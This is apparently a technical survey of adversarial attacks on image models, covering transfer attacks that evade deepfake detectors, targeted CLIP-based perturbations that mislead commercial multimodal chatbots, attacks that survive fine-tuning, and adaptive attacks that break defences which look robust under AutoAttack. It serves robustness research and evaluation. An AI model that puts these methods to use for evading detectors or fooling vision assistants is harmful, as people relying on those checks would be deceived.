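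An attacker can use the ensemble without knowing the target's family, which is its advantage. It isn't always the strongest attack, because images made on Corvi's detector alone hurt Wang's detector more than the ensemble's images did. Random noise with the same limit caused a drop of at most 15.9%, so ordinary image damage doesn't explain the results.

Leaving out one detector is an easier test than it sounds, because related detectors remain in the ensemble. For example, Corvi's detector is among the surrogates whenever Wang's is the target. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also tested detectors from outside the original seven. Four simple ones they built themselves lost only 12.6% to 27.7% of their AUROC at 16/255, and five from other teams lost between 20.0% and 81.1%. All nine became less reliable, but most did much better than the leave-one-out figures suggest.

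CWA transferred better than plain PGD at smaller perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the average leave-one-out drop was 85.7% for CWA and 70.6% for PGD. At 32/255, the two were nearly equal.

Ordinary handling of the pictures weakened the attack considerably. These are the leave-one-out results at 16/255 after several common operations:

| Operation after the attack | Ojha | Koutlis | Corvi | Wang | Cavia |
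|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 94.3% | 87.0% | 73.5% | 54.7% |
| Shrink to 64 × 64 and enlarge again | 13.0% | 52.5% | 60.9% | 27.4% | 3.2% |
| Random 64 × 64 crop, enlarged | 31.9% | 42.6% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 7.7% |
| JPEG compression | 45.2% | 67.2% | 83.2% | 72.8% | 55.6% |

Eddoubi and colleagues compared each result with the detector's AUROC on pictures that were neither attacked nor resized, so part of the remaining drop comes from the resizing or cropping itself. Both operations are severe, since a 64 × 64 picture has 6% as many pixels as the 256 × 256 original. The results are also weak evidence that resizing works as a defence, because nobody designed these attacks to survive it. An attacker could use Expectation over Transformation to average over such operations, though Eddoubi and colleagues expect that to reduce transfer to unseen detectors.

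### Commercial systems

Attack images also fool some products whose weights are private. Eddoubi and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images, before and after the attack. Sightengine's detector recognised 66% of them as generated before the attack and none afterwards. Hive's recognised 60% before and 44% afterwards, a difference of eight images. The sample is small, but it shows that two products with similar accuracy on unaltered images can differ greatly under attack.

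Liu and colleagues tested commercial chatbots that accept pictures. They made targeted attacks on 12 public CLIP models, asked each chatbot to describe the pictures and had a GPT model judge whether the description mentioned the attacker's chosen object. Averaged over five objects, the success rates were:

| System | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
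| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% |

The headline success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o applies to only three of the five objects, at the larger budget. For "car" it was 52%. This measure counts an attack as successful even if the description mentions the real object alongside the chosen one. Under a stricter measure that rejected visibly corrupted pictures, the success rate at a budget of 8/255 was above 30% for most objects.

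Changes made with a budget of 16/255 are hard to call invisible. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attacked pictures with the originals using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The average score was 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, and they decline to call the changes imperceptible.

The chatbots in the table date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The attack method is more likely to keep working. CLIP models are public, and images made to attack them can also fool a commercial system that has learned similar picture features, even if that system's weights are private.

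## Does a fine-tuned model inherit the robustness or weakness of its base?

A fine-tuned model usually inherits the weaknesses of its base, but it keeps the base's robustness only under some kinds of fine-tuning. Transfer attacks work best between similar models, so if a company fine-tunes a public base into a private model, anyone can download the base and use it to develop attacks on the private model.

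### What each way of adapting a base leaves unchanged

A classifier's encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns the features into one logit per class. A team with its own classes needs a new last layer but can choose how much of the encoder to retrain.

| Method | What the team trains | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | The new last layer | The encoder's weights and features |
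| Partial fine-tuning | The last layer and some layers before it | The early layers and their features |
| Adapters, such as LoRA and AdaptFormer | The last layer and small added modules | The original weights, but not the features |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | Nothing for certain |

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 768 × 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-8 update has only 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% as many. The original matrix stays frozen, but the update changes the layer's output and everything computed from it.

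The most accurate way to fine-tune depends on the task. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) adapted a face-recognition network to 65 new people. Training only the last layer gave 98.6% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for full fine-tuning. When they adapted an ImageNet network to flowers, training only the last layer gave 43.6%, compared with 95.6% for full fine-tuning.

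### Attacking the features instead of the answer

An attacker who has only the base model doesn't know the new classes, so they can't lower the correct class's logit. Wang and colleagues first tried attacking the base model's own ImageNet or face classes and giving the resulting images to the adapted models, but fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled them.

Their alternative was to copy the features of another picture. With φ_K(x) as the output of the base's layer K, the attacker starts from a picture x, picks a target picture x_t and solves

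$$\min_{x'}\ \|\varphi_K(x')-\varphi_K(x_t)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)<P$$

where d measures the visible difference between two pictures and P is the budget. Each later layer receives only what layer K passes on. If the team left the first K layers unchanged and the match is perfect, the model must give both pictures the same answer, whatever the team did to the layers after K.

| Task | Layers the team trained | Success, chosen class | Success, any wrong class |
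|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last layer | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last layer | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | All | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack is ineffective against full fine-tuning. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the tasks differ in their budgets and the flower model has a different architecture from the rest. The table also covers only one attack.

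Hiding which base a model came from may not protect it, because an attacker may still be able to identify the base. For each of seven public bases, Wang and colleagues made images that drove the base's final features to zero. If the hidden model used that base with a new last layer, these images made its logits almost equal. They detected this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which was at most 0.058 for the right base and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The method failed on models with more retrained layers.

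### Attacks that survive full fine-tuning

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning and found that the early layers moved least. Those layers detect edges and textures, which most tasks need. Ban and Dong therefore built one noise pattern δ, to be added to every picture, that makes the first layer's output as large as possible:

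$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|\varphi_1(x+\delta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05$$

The resulting activations overwhelm the useful ones in the later layers. The full version adds random noise images to the training images so that the pattern depends less on the base model's data.

An attack that is stronger on a base model can be weaker on models fine-tuned from it, so testing only on the base model's own classes can rank attacks in the wrong order. On a ResNet-101, the simplest version of Ban and Dong's attack caused an error rate of 37.4% on ImageNet and 67.0% on average across ten fine-tuned tasks. The best competing pattern caused an error rate of 94.6% on ImageNet but 59.4% on the fine-tuned tasks.

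Later attacks tailor the perturbation to each image or try to make the model give a particular answer. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts by making the first layer's features point in a different direction from the original ones, measured by cosine similarity. If the cosine stays above 0.25, it attacks the middle and deep layers together, keeps the four whose features changed most, and attacks those again. Which layers are weakest depends on the pretraining. They are the first three in a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches (MAE), but the last two in one pretrained on labels.

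*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to generate one noise pattern or one patch for all pictures. The aim is to move a picture's features far from their original class, because a picture pushed just over the base's boundary may be classified correctly again once fine-tuning moves that boundary. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to copying the features of a chosen picture, but trains a generator to produce the change for each image.

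| Attack | Change allowed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong, one pattern | About 13/255 | 72.2%, 77.8% and 95.3% on three bases, after fine-tuning |
| Zhou and colleagues, one pattern | 10/255 | 61% to 88%, depending on the encoder |
| Zhou and colleagues, one patch | 3% of the picture | 78% to 95%, depending on the encoder |
| Zheng and colleagues, each picture | 10/255 | 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% with LoRA, 95.3% with AdaptFormer |
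| Lei and colleagues, chosen class | No figure given | 84% to 100% on six encoders, after full fine-tuning |

These rates look inflated. Ban and Dong, and Zheng and colleagues, include errors that the model would have made anyway. Lei and colleagues count a success whenever the model labels a picture as the chosen class, so with ten equally common classes, an attack that did nothing would score about 10%. The stated noise budgets are also at least 2.5 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Success rates above 90% are still far higher than these counting rules can explain, and they overturn the 2018 conclusion that full fine-tuning protects a model.

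Lei and colleagues' result needs more caution. Their main encoders are small ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and they attribute the attacks' high success after fine-tuning to the fact that the encoders' weights barely changed. Longer or more aggressive fine-tuning might give a different result. They also attacked CLIP, with average success rates from 89% to nearly 100%, but they did not fine-tune it.

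Inherited weakness extends beyond classification. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used PGD to turn DINOv2's features away from their original direction, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They first subtracted the average feature vector, because a large shared component can hide differences. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average of (10, 0), their cosine is −1. One attacked image could mislead both a classifier and a segmentation model built on the same frozen encoder. An attack designed for either task did more damage to that task but transferred poorly to the other. Testing only with feature attacks therefore underestimates the damage that an attacker who knows the task could do.

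### What a combination of base attacks adds

Most of these studies report one attack at a time. Zheng and colleagues compared theirs with Ban and Dong's pattern and with NRDM, an older attack that distorts the features at one fixed layer. These are average success rates on ten tasks after full fine-tuning:

| How the base learned | NRDM | Ban and Dong | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| From labels (AugReg) | 93.6% | 34.4% | 96.4% |
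| Filling in patches (MAE) | 71.4% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Without labels (DINO) | 82.5% | 23.0% | 88.1% |

NRDM alone has an average success rate of 82.5% across the three bases, and Ban and Dong's pattern averages 50.7%. Taking the better of the two for each base would give 90.3%, and counting each picture as a success if either attack works would give a rate at least as high. A tester who tried only Ban and Dong's pattern would have judged the DINO models fairly safe. The newest attack targets layers selected to suit the base, which removes most of the benefit of combining the older two.

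The choice of loss also matters. When Lei and colleagues measured the distance between features by cosine instead of ℓ2, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 0% on one encoder but rose from 73.4% to 100% on another.

An attacker can also fine-tune several models and use them as surrogates. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors using six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. For an attack that averages over small rotations and shifts, transfer was 21 points higher when the surrogate and target had the same kind of pretraining.

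On average, adversarial images made on one detector fooled another 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the averaging attack. When Mamede and colleagues counted any success by either attack from any permitted surrogate, the rate was 64.5%, even though they excluded surrogates with the target's design or its full set of fakes. Averages can therefore greatly understate a detector's vulnerability, but 64.5% is a generous estimate of what an attacker could do because it allows 60 to 80 attacked versions of each picture. An attacker with a single attempt wouldn't know which version to send.

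AutoAttack's low rate also shows that a strong white-box test is not always a strong transfer attack. The averaging attack pushed its images past the surrogate's decision boundary by a set margin, which probably helped them stay adversarial when that boundary shifted slightly.

### Why a new last layer can preserve robustness

Suppose the base is adversarially trained and the team trains only a new last layer. Let R(x) be the furthest that any permitted change can move the features of picture x:

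$$R(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|_2$$

If w_y and w_t are the last layer's weights for the correct class and a rival, no attack can reduce the correct class's lead over that rival by more than

$$\|w_y-w_t\|_2\,R(x)$$

With a weight difference of 3 and an R of 2, the lead can fall by at most 6, so a picture with a lead of 8 is safe but one with a lead of 4 might not be. The encoder alone determines R, so if the base is robust, its features move little whichever last layer is added. Robust accuracy can still vary, because the leads and weights depend on the new classes. An attack on the base can't certify the new model, because it shows only that R is at least as large as the movement the attack produced.

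In 2020, Shafahi and co-workers tested whether robustness carries over by retraining adversarially trained networks on ordinary images from a new task. Most of the robustness survived when they retrained only the last layer, but it fell sharply as they retrained more of the network. They measured robustness with PGD rather than an ensemble of attacks.

In the same year, Salman and co-workers found that robust ImageNet bases often gave better clean accuracy on new tasks than standard bases, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. That makes a robust base more attractive, but it doesn't show whether the adapted models resist attacks.

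### Why full fine-tuning can erase it

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose a picture has two useful signals. An obvious shape adds 2 to the correct class's lead, and an attacker can reduce that by 1. A faint texture adds 1, but an attacker can reduce that by 4. A robust base ignores the texture, so the lead is 2 normally and 1 under the worst attack.

If fine-tuning now gives the texture a weight of 0.5, the normal lead rises to 2.5, and with two classes the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.13 to 0.08. The worst-case lead becomes 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5, so the attack makes the model misclassify the picture. Fine-tuning has lowered the loss but removed the model's robustness on this picture. Training a new last layer on a frozen encoder can't make the same change if the encoder barely represents the texture.

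A randomly initialised last layer makes the problem worse. Its early errors send large gradients back into the encoder, which can distort good features before the last layer has learned to use them. One remedy is to train the last layer first. Shafahi and co-workers instead trained the whole network with a penalty for moving its features away from those of the robust base, which preserves some of its robustness.

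Ban and Dong saw a related loss while fine-tuning an ordinary base model on STL-10, a ten-class photo set. After 5 passes through the data, the model was 95.4% accurate on unaltered pictures and 55.0% accurate under their noise pattern. By pass 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, while accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%. That 26-point drop is large compared with the gain in clean accuracy, though it is somewhat exaggerated because they picked pass 5 for its peak robustness.

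The robustness of models fine-tuned with adapters is harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained transformer, then attacked the resulting models with adversarial examples made on the base. The attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% with LoRA, and they concluded that LoRA is more vulnerable. That is true for attacks made on the base, but such attacks work better on a model that is closer to its base. The LoRA model could still be more robust than the fully fine-tuned one when the attacker has the weights of the model under attack.

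The attacks' low success after full fine-tuning is equally ambiguous. Djilani and colleagues found that attack images made on robust models tend to work poorly on standard ones, so the fine-tuned model may have resisted the attacks because it had lost its robustness and become more like a standard model. Only a white-box attack on the fine-tuned model could show whether this happened, and Zheng and colleagues ran only transfer attacks.

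### Robust CLIP encoders

Two methods make CLIP's image encoder robust before anyone adapts it. TeCoA, from 2022, trains the encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures so that each one still matches the text for its correct label. Much of the resulting robustness carries over to classes outside ImageNet. FARE, which Schlarmann and co-workers introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It compares the new encoder φ with the original φ₀ and minimises

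$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

This trains the encoder so that attacks move its features only a little, which is what a new last layer needs. If a picture's new features stay within a distance r of its original ones under any allowed attack, the unaltered picture's new features are also within r, so an attack can move the new features by at most 2r. Because the clean features stay close to CLIP's, a classifier or chatbot built on the original encoder can use the new one without retraining.

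The main TeCoA results were measured with PGD. The FARE study used a stronger test for classification, AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD. It left out FAB and Square Attack, which probably matters little for adversarially trained encoders. Neither method protects a model whose whole encoder is later fine-tuned on unaltered images.

### Making the model robust during fine-tuning

A team can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, with two training losses and three ways of updating the weights. It tested the resulting 1,440 models under five types of image change. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, even compared with bases that were already robust. So a robust base matters most when a team fine-tunes on ordinary images.

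The attack used in fine-tuning affects which attacks the model resists afterward. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained with labels on CIFAR-10 images containing Ban and Dong's adversarial noise. The model then kept 97.9% accuracy against that noise but only 26.3% against Zheng's attack. Fine-tuning on Zheng's attack instead gave 90.5% accuracy against Ban and Dong's noise and 87.8% against Zheng's, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.7% to 90.5%. The attacks were all made on the base model, so even the second model may fail a white-box test.

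Published defences of the base model also fail to stop some attacks. When Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained the encoder, their noise pattern became slightly less effective, but a stronger version still worked, and the training did not weaken their patch.

### What a test of the base can and can't tell

If a team trains only the last layer, the model computes the same features for each picture as its base does. A tester can therefore run attack images made against the base's features through the new last layer and measure the new model's accuracy. This accuracy is an upper bound on the new model's robust accuracy, as long as the attack images are of the kind it will have to classify. Figures from ImageNet don't show how far an attacker can move the features of an X-ray or a scanned form.

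If a standard base model fails under tiny changes to its input images, it will probably still fail after ordinary fine-tuning, whichever method the team uses. A robust base model's good score is much weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model will be robust. It supports some optimism if the team trained only a new last layer, but after adapters or full fine-tuning, the team has to measure robustness again with attacks that use the new model's own gradients.

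The choice of attacks also affects how robust a fine-tuned model appears. In the 326-model comparison, the apparent advantage of fully fine-tuned self-supervised models disappeared under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning may also introduce gradient masking that the base didn't have, for instance if the new last layer produces very large logits.

Some attacks may not run on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned classifiers often have only two or three classes, and AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss needs at least four. Mamede and colleagues had to drop the DLR attack for their two-class detectors, which left them with cross-entropy Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack. Targeted Auto-PGD is usually the strongest attack in AutoAttack, so a test without it needs a replacement, such as an attack on the plain difference between the two logits.

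The perturbation budget, ε, also needs checking. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) tests fine-tuned convolutional networks against attacks with ε from 0.001 to 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so we can't learn anything about the model or its base from errors at that budget.

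## What can a combined attack still miss?

A combined attack misses every image that all of its component attacks miss. AutoAttack's four attacks use different losses and search methods, but three of them rely on the model's gradients and the fourth relies on its scores. If a defence makes both unreliable, a model can withstand all four attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

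Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal "no-free-lunch" rule: for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. The rule also covers fixed ensembles, because running four attacks in a set order amounts to one longer attack.

A team can select a defense that only appears robust without intending to cheat. Suppose it tries 20 designs, each with a true robust accuracy of 20%. AutoAttack measures 19 of them correctly but gives 60% for one that happens to mask its gradients. The team keeps that design because it has the best score, although it is no more robust than the others.

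Researchers have also run AutoAttack on four of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke with hand-designed attacks in 2020. It succeeded only partly on two of them, while the hand-designed attacks broke both completely. It also cannot run directly on many defences that detect and reject suspicious images, because the attacker must evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

### How researchers build an adaptive attack

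An adaptive attack starts from the defence's own design. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues matched a technique to each of their three kinds of obscured gradient. For random models they averaged gradients, as described earlier. For steps such as rounding, they used the other trick described earlier, running the step but ignoring it in the gradient, which they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a defence g cleans the picture before the classifier f sees it, and g(x) is close to x, the attacker uses

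$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here z is the cleaned image, and the slope of g is treated as 1. Leaving g out of both calculations works far worse, and on some defences it doesn't work at all.

The remaining technique is for defences that run a long optimisation on each image. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the optimisation leaves h(z) unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient with respect to z without differentiating through the optimisation.

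With these techniques, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences that obscured their gradients, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% against attacks with about half the budget.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own makers, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 that they examined, using only known techniques. Their procedure runs roughly as follows:

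1. Read the paper and the code, looking for parts that might stop an attack without making the classifier robust.
2. Turn each suspicion into a small experiment. For example, attack the classifier with the suspicious part removed, or lift the budget and check that the attack then always succeeds.
3. Write a loss that a search can follow and that rises only when the picture gets closer to fooling the whole defence.
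4. Choose a search method that suits the loss, which may be a black-box one if the gradients are poor.
5. Work out why the remaining pictures survive, and repeat. Add complexity only when a simpler attack has failed.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. One of the 13 defences has a detector for each class and rejects a picture if the predicted class's detector gives a low score. Its makers attacked it by first fooling the classifier and then raising the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. Suppose the classifier predicts "dog", but the truck detector has the highest score. The attack keeps raising the truck score, and the dog detector still rejects the picture. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into choosing it and then raised that class's detector score. Their attack lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with the detectors set to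 reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

Another defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. The original evaluation used BPDA but handled the randomness by restarting the attack, which did not reduce the noise in each gradient. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%. On a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, although the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Adding ME-Net therefore made the model less robust, probably because the attack used during training was too weak.

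### A model that hides its gradients and answers at random

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence that withstands all of AutoAttack's attacks. They built it to study the test rather than to offer a robust model.

They started with an ordinary classifier, froze its weights and put a small denoising network in front of it. This front end contains a skip connection, which adds the original picture back to the network's output. They trained only the front end, on attacked pictures, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. After training, the front end hardly changed pictures, and accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same.

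A function can barely change its input and still ruin the gradient. Take

$$g(x)=x+0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

The output never differs from x by more than 0.001, but the slope is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11. An attacker who follows that slope will often move the pixel the wrong way. The trained front end needn't contain such a wave, but the example shows how a tiny change to the picture can come with a large change to the gradient. Boytsov and colleagues found the strength of the masking surprising because every part of the network has a proper gradient, and engineers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow.

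The second ingredient is a random choice. The defended model holds three classifiers, each with its own front end, and picks one at random every time it runs. Here the ensemble is in the model, not in the attack. These are accuracies for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with standard training and a budget of 8/255:

| Model | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
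| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One, with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops the gradient attacks, but Square Attack still breaks a single classifier. Choosing among classifiers at random hampers Square Attack. It keeps a change only when the score improves, and a switch to another classifier can also improve the score. Averaging the scores over repeated runs, as Croce and Hein did for random models, should weaken that protection. With both the front end and the random choice, accuracy was still 70% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined.

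The adaptive attack is simpler. Because the front end changes the image very little, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier alone and uses it against the full model. Ten steps of PGD with five restarts were enough.

For the best random ensembles with standard classifiers behind the front ends, the results were:

| Pictures | No attack | AutoAttack's attacks | Adaptive attack | Best RobustBench model at the time |
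|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

The AutoAttack figures have a margin of error of 5 to 9 points because Boytsov and colleagues tested only 500 images from each CIFAR dataset and 200 from ImageNet. This is small compared with the 50 to 70 points that the adaptive attack removed.

A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 used adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends. Its adaptive attack was also different. It used Auto-PGD to create adversarial images against the classifier alone, then fed them to the full model.

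| Model and training budget | No attack | Gradient attacks | With Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| One classifier, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random choice of three, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Random choice of three, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The often-quoted figures of 90.8% and 18.2% come from this experiment, not the one with standard classifiers. Adversarial training makes the false result more extreme, since AutoAttack removes fewer than four points of accuracy. Adversarial training also gives the model some robustness that survives the adaptive attack. The 45.2% in the last row is in the range that adversarial training produces by itself, so there is little reason to attribute any of it to the front ends.

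Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different network designs, with adversarial training and no front ends. Ordinary PGD reduced the ensembles' accuracy to about 65%, but AutoAttack reduced it to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the members' average accuracy when PGD attacked them individually.

RobustBench doesn't accept random models, so this defence could never have topped the leaderboard, but a team testing its own model has no such filter. When the AutoAttack software detects randomness, it prints only an easily missed warning, and the version it then recommends contains only gradient attacks. A model can also become random by accident, if someone leaves it in training mode so that it keeps switching off random units.

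### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The second case is a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in earnest in 2024. It reached high robust accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced images that looked meaningful. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced something like a cat. Robust models often behave this way, which made the claim of robustness more believable.

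The defence stacks several copies of the picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and other random changes. It also attaches a small classifier to several of the network's layers, so that each layer gives its own logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines them:

1. For each layer, subtract the highest logit, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
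3. For each class, take the k-th highest score across the layers. The released code uses the third highest.

Take three layers and two classes, with k = 2:

| Layer | Logits for cat, dog | After step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3 | 0, −2 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 0, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 9 | −8, 0 |

Step 2 changes nothing here, because the highest score in each column is already 0. The second-highest scores are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is "cat". A plain average of the logits would give 3.3 for cat and 5 for dog, so the third layer alone would change the answer to "dog".

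The same rule hides useful gradients. If an attacker raises layer 1's dog score from −2 to −1.5, the second-highest dog score stays at −1 and the output doesn't change. The attacker gets no gradient from layer 1 until its score rises above −1.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They first checked the original attack with a test designed by Zimmermann and co-workers, which retrains the model's last layer so that every picture has an adversarial version within the budget, then runs the attack. An adequate attack should find nearly all of these versions, but the original attack found 60%, so its failures on the real model were poor evidence of robustness.

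Their own attack made pictures on a version of the model with plain averaging in place of CrossMax, and then gave those pictures to the real model. These are the robust accuracies as they added each change:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + pictures made on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
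| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had been attacking the same defence independently, and the corrected paper includes their results. They also replaced CrossMax and averaged 100 gradients per step, but used Auto-PGD. Their attack reduced accuracy to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on CIFAR-100. Starting the search with three times the permitted budget and shrinking it to the real limit by the end made the attack slightly stronger. With 1,000 steps as well, accuracy fell to 13.8% and 15.9%.

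Taking the better of the two teams' attacks gave 10.9% and 13.6%, at most 0.4 points below the stronger attack alone, which is less than one picture in a test set of 100. Replacing AutoAttack with an attack designed for CrossMax had lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by 50 points, so tailoring the attack to the defence mattered far more than the number of attacks.

These results cover the models that the released code produces. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported somewhat higher figures for larger models and adversarially trained versions, but they did not release those models.

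The first version of the paper, by four of the present authors, had a bug in the attack code that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Fort found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the finished attack pictures and a second program, which shares no code with the attack, tests them. A bug can make a robust model look broken, just as a weak attack can make a broken model look robust, so a tester has as much reason to check the result when accuracy collapses as when it holds.

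### When one half of the loss drowns out the other

Both cases so far involve unusual defences, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found a related fault in adversarially trained models. Testers usually trust standard attacks to measure the robustness of these models.

Most attacks try to raise the margin z_max − z_y, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The gradient of the margin is the sum of two parts: one raises the wrong logit and one lowers the correct logit. If the parts disagree and one is much larger, the attack follows that one, even when the smaller part points towards an error. Suppose the attacker may change a single value by up to 2 in either direction:

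| Change | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

At the starting point, the correct logit falls by 3 per unit as the value increases, while the wrong logit falls by 2. The margin therefore rises by 1 per unit, so the attack increases the value. It ends at +2 with a margin of −1.5, and the model still classifies the picture correctly. An attack that followed only the wrong logit would have ended at −2, where the model makes an error.

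To measure how lopsided a gradient is, Ma and colleagues look only at the pixels where the two parts disagree. They add up the size of the margin's gradient over the pixels where the wrong logit's part is larger, giving r₁, and over those where the correct logit's part is larger, giving r₂. The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\text{GIR}=\max\Big(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big)$$

If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 3, the ratio is 3. Ma and colleagues found much higher ratios in four adversarially trained models than in a standard model or one with ordinary adversarial training. On those four, PGD on the wrong logit alone beat PGD on the full margin, although it uses only half the information. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause, a method that trains the model toward, say, 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%.

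Their Margin Decomposition attack uses that finding in two stages. Each run first optimizes one part of the margin alone, raising the wrong logit on even-numbered restarts and lowering the correct one on odd-numbered restarts, then uses the full margin for the remaining steps. On 6 of 17 defended models, it brought robust accuracy more than 2% below the result of the best other single attack. A version that combines several such attacks beat AutoAttack on most of the models.

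Cross-entropy and DLR share this blind spot. They are different losses, but both combine the same two parts, so switching from one to the other may not help. The usual warning signs of obscured gradients don't reveal the problem either. The gain is small next to the collapses described above, and most of the 17 models showed no such fault. Imbalanced gradients are therefore more a reason to distrust the last few points of a robustness score than to distrust adversarial training.

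Talluri describes a similar 2025 finding by Li and co-workers that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings of its batch size, learning rate and balance between accuracy and robustness. Knowing which method was used to train a model therefore doesn't guarantee that standard attacks will work on it.

### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Purification uses the same process as a defence. The system adds enough random noise to mask an attacker's change, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The method is attractive because a team could put such a filter in front of any off-the-shelf model without retraining it.

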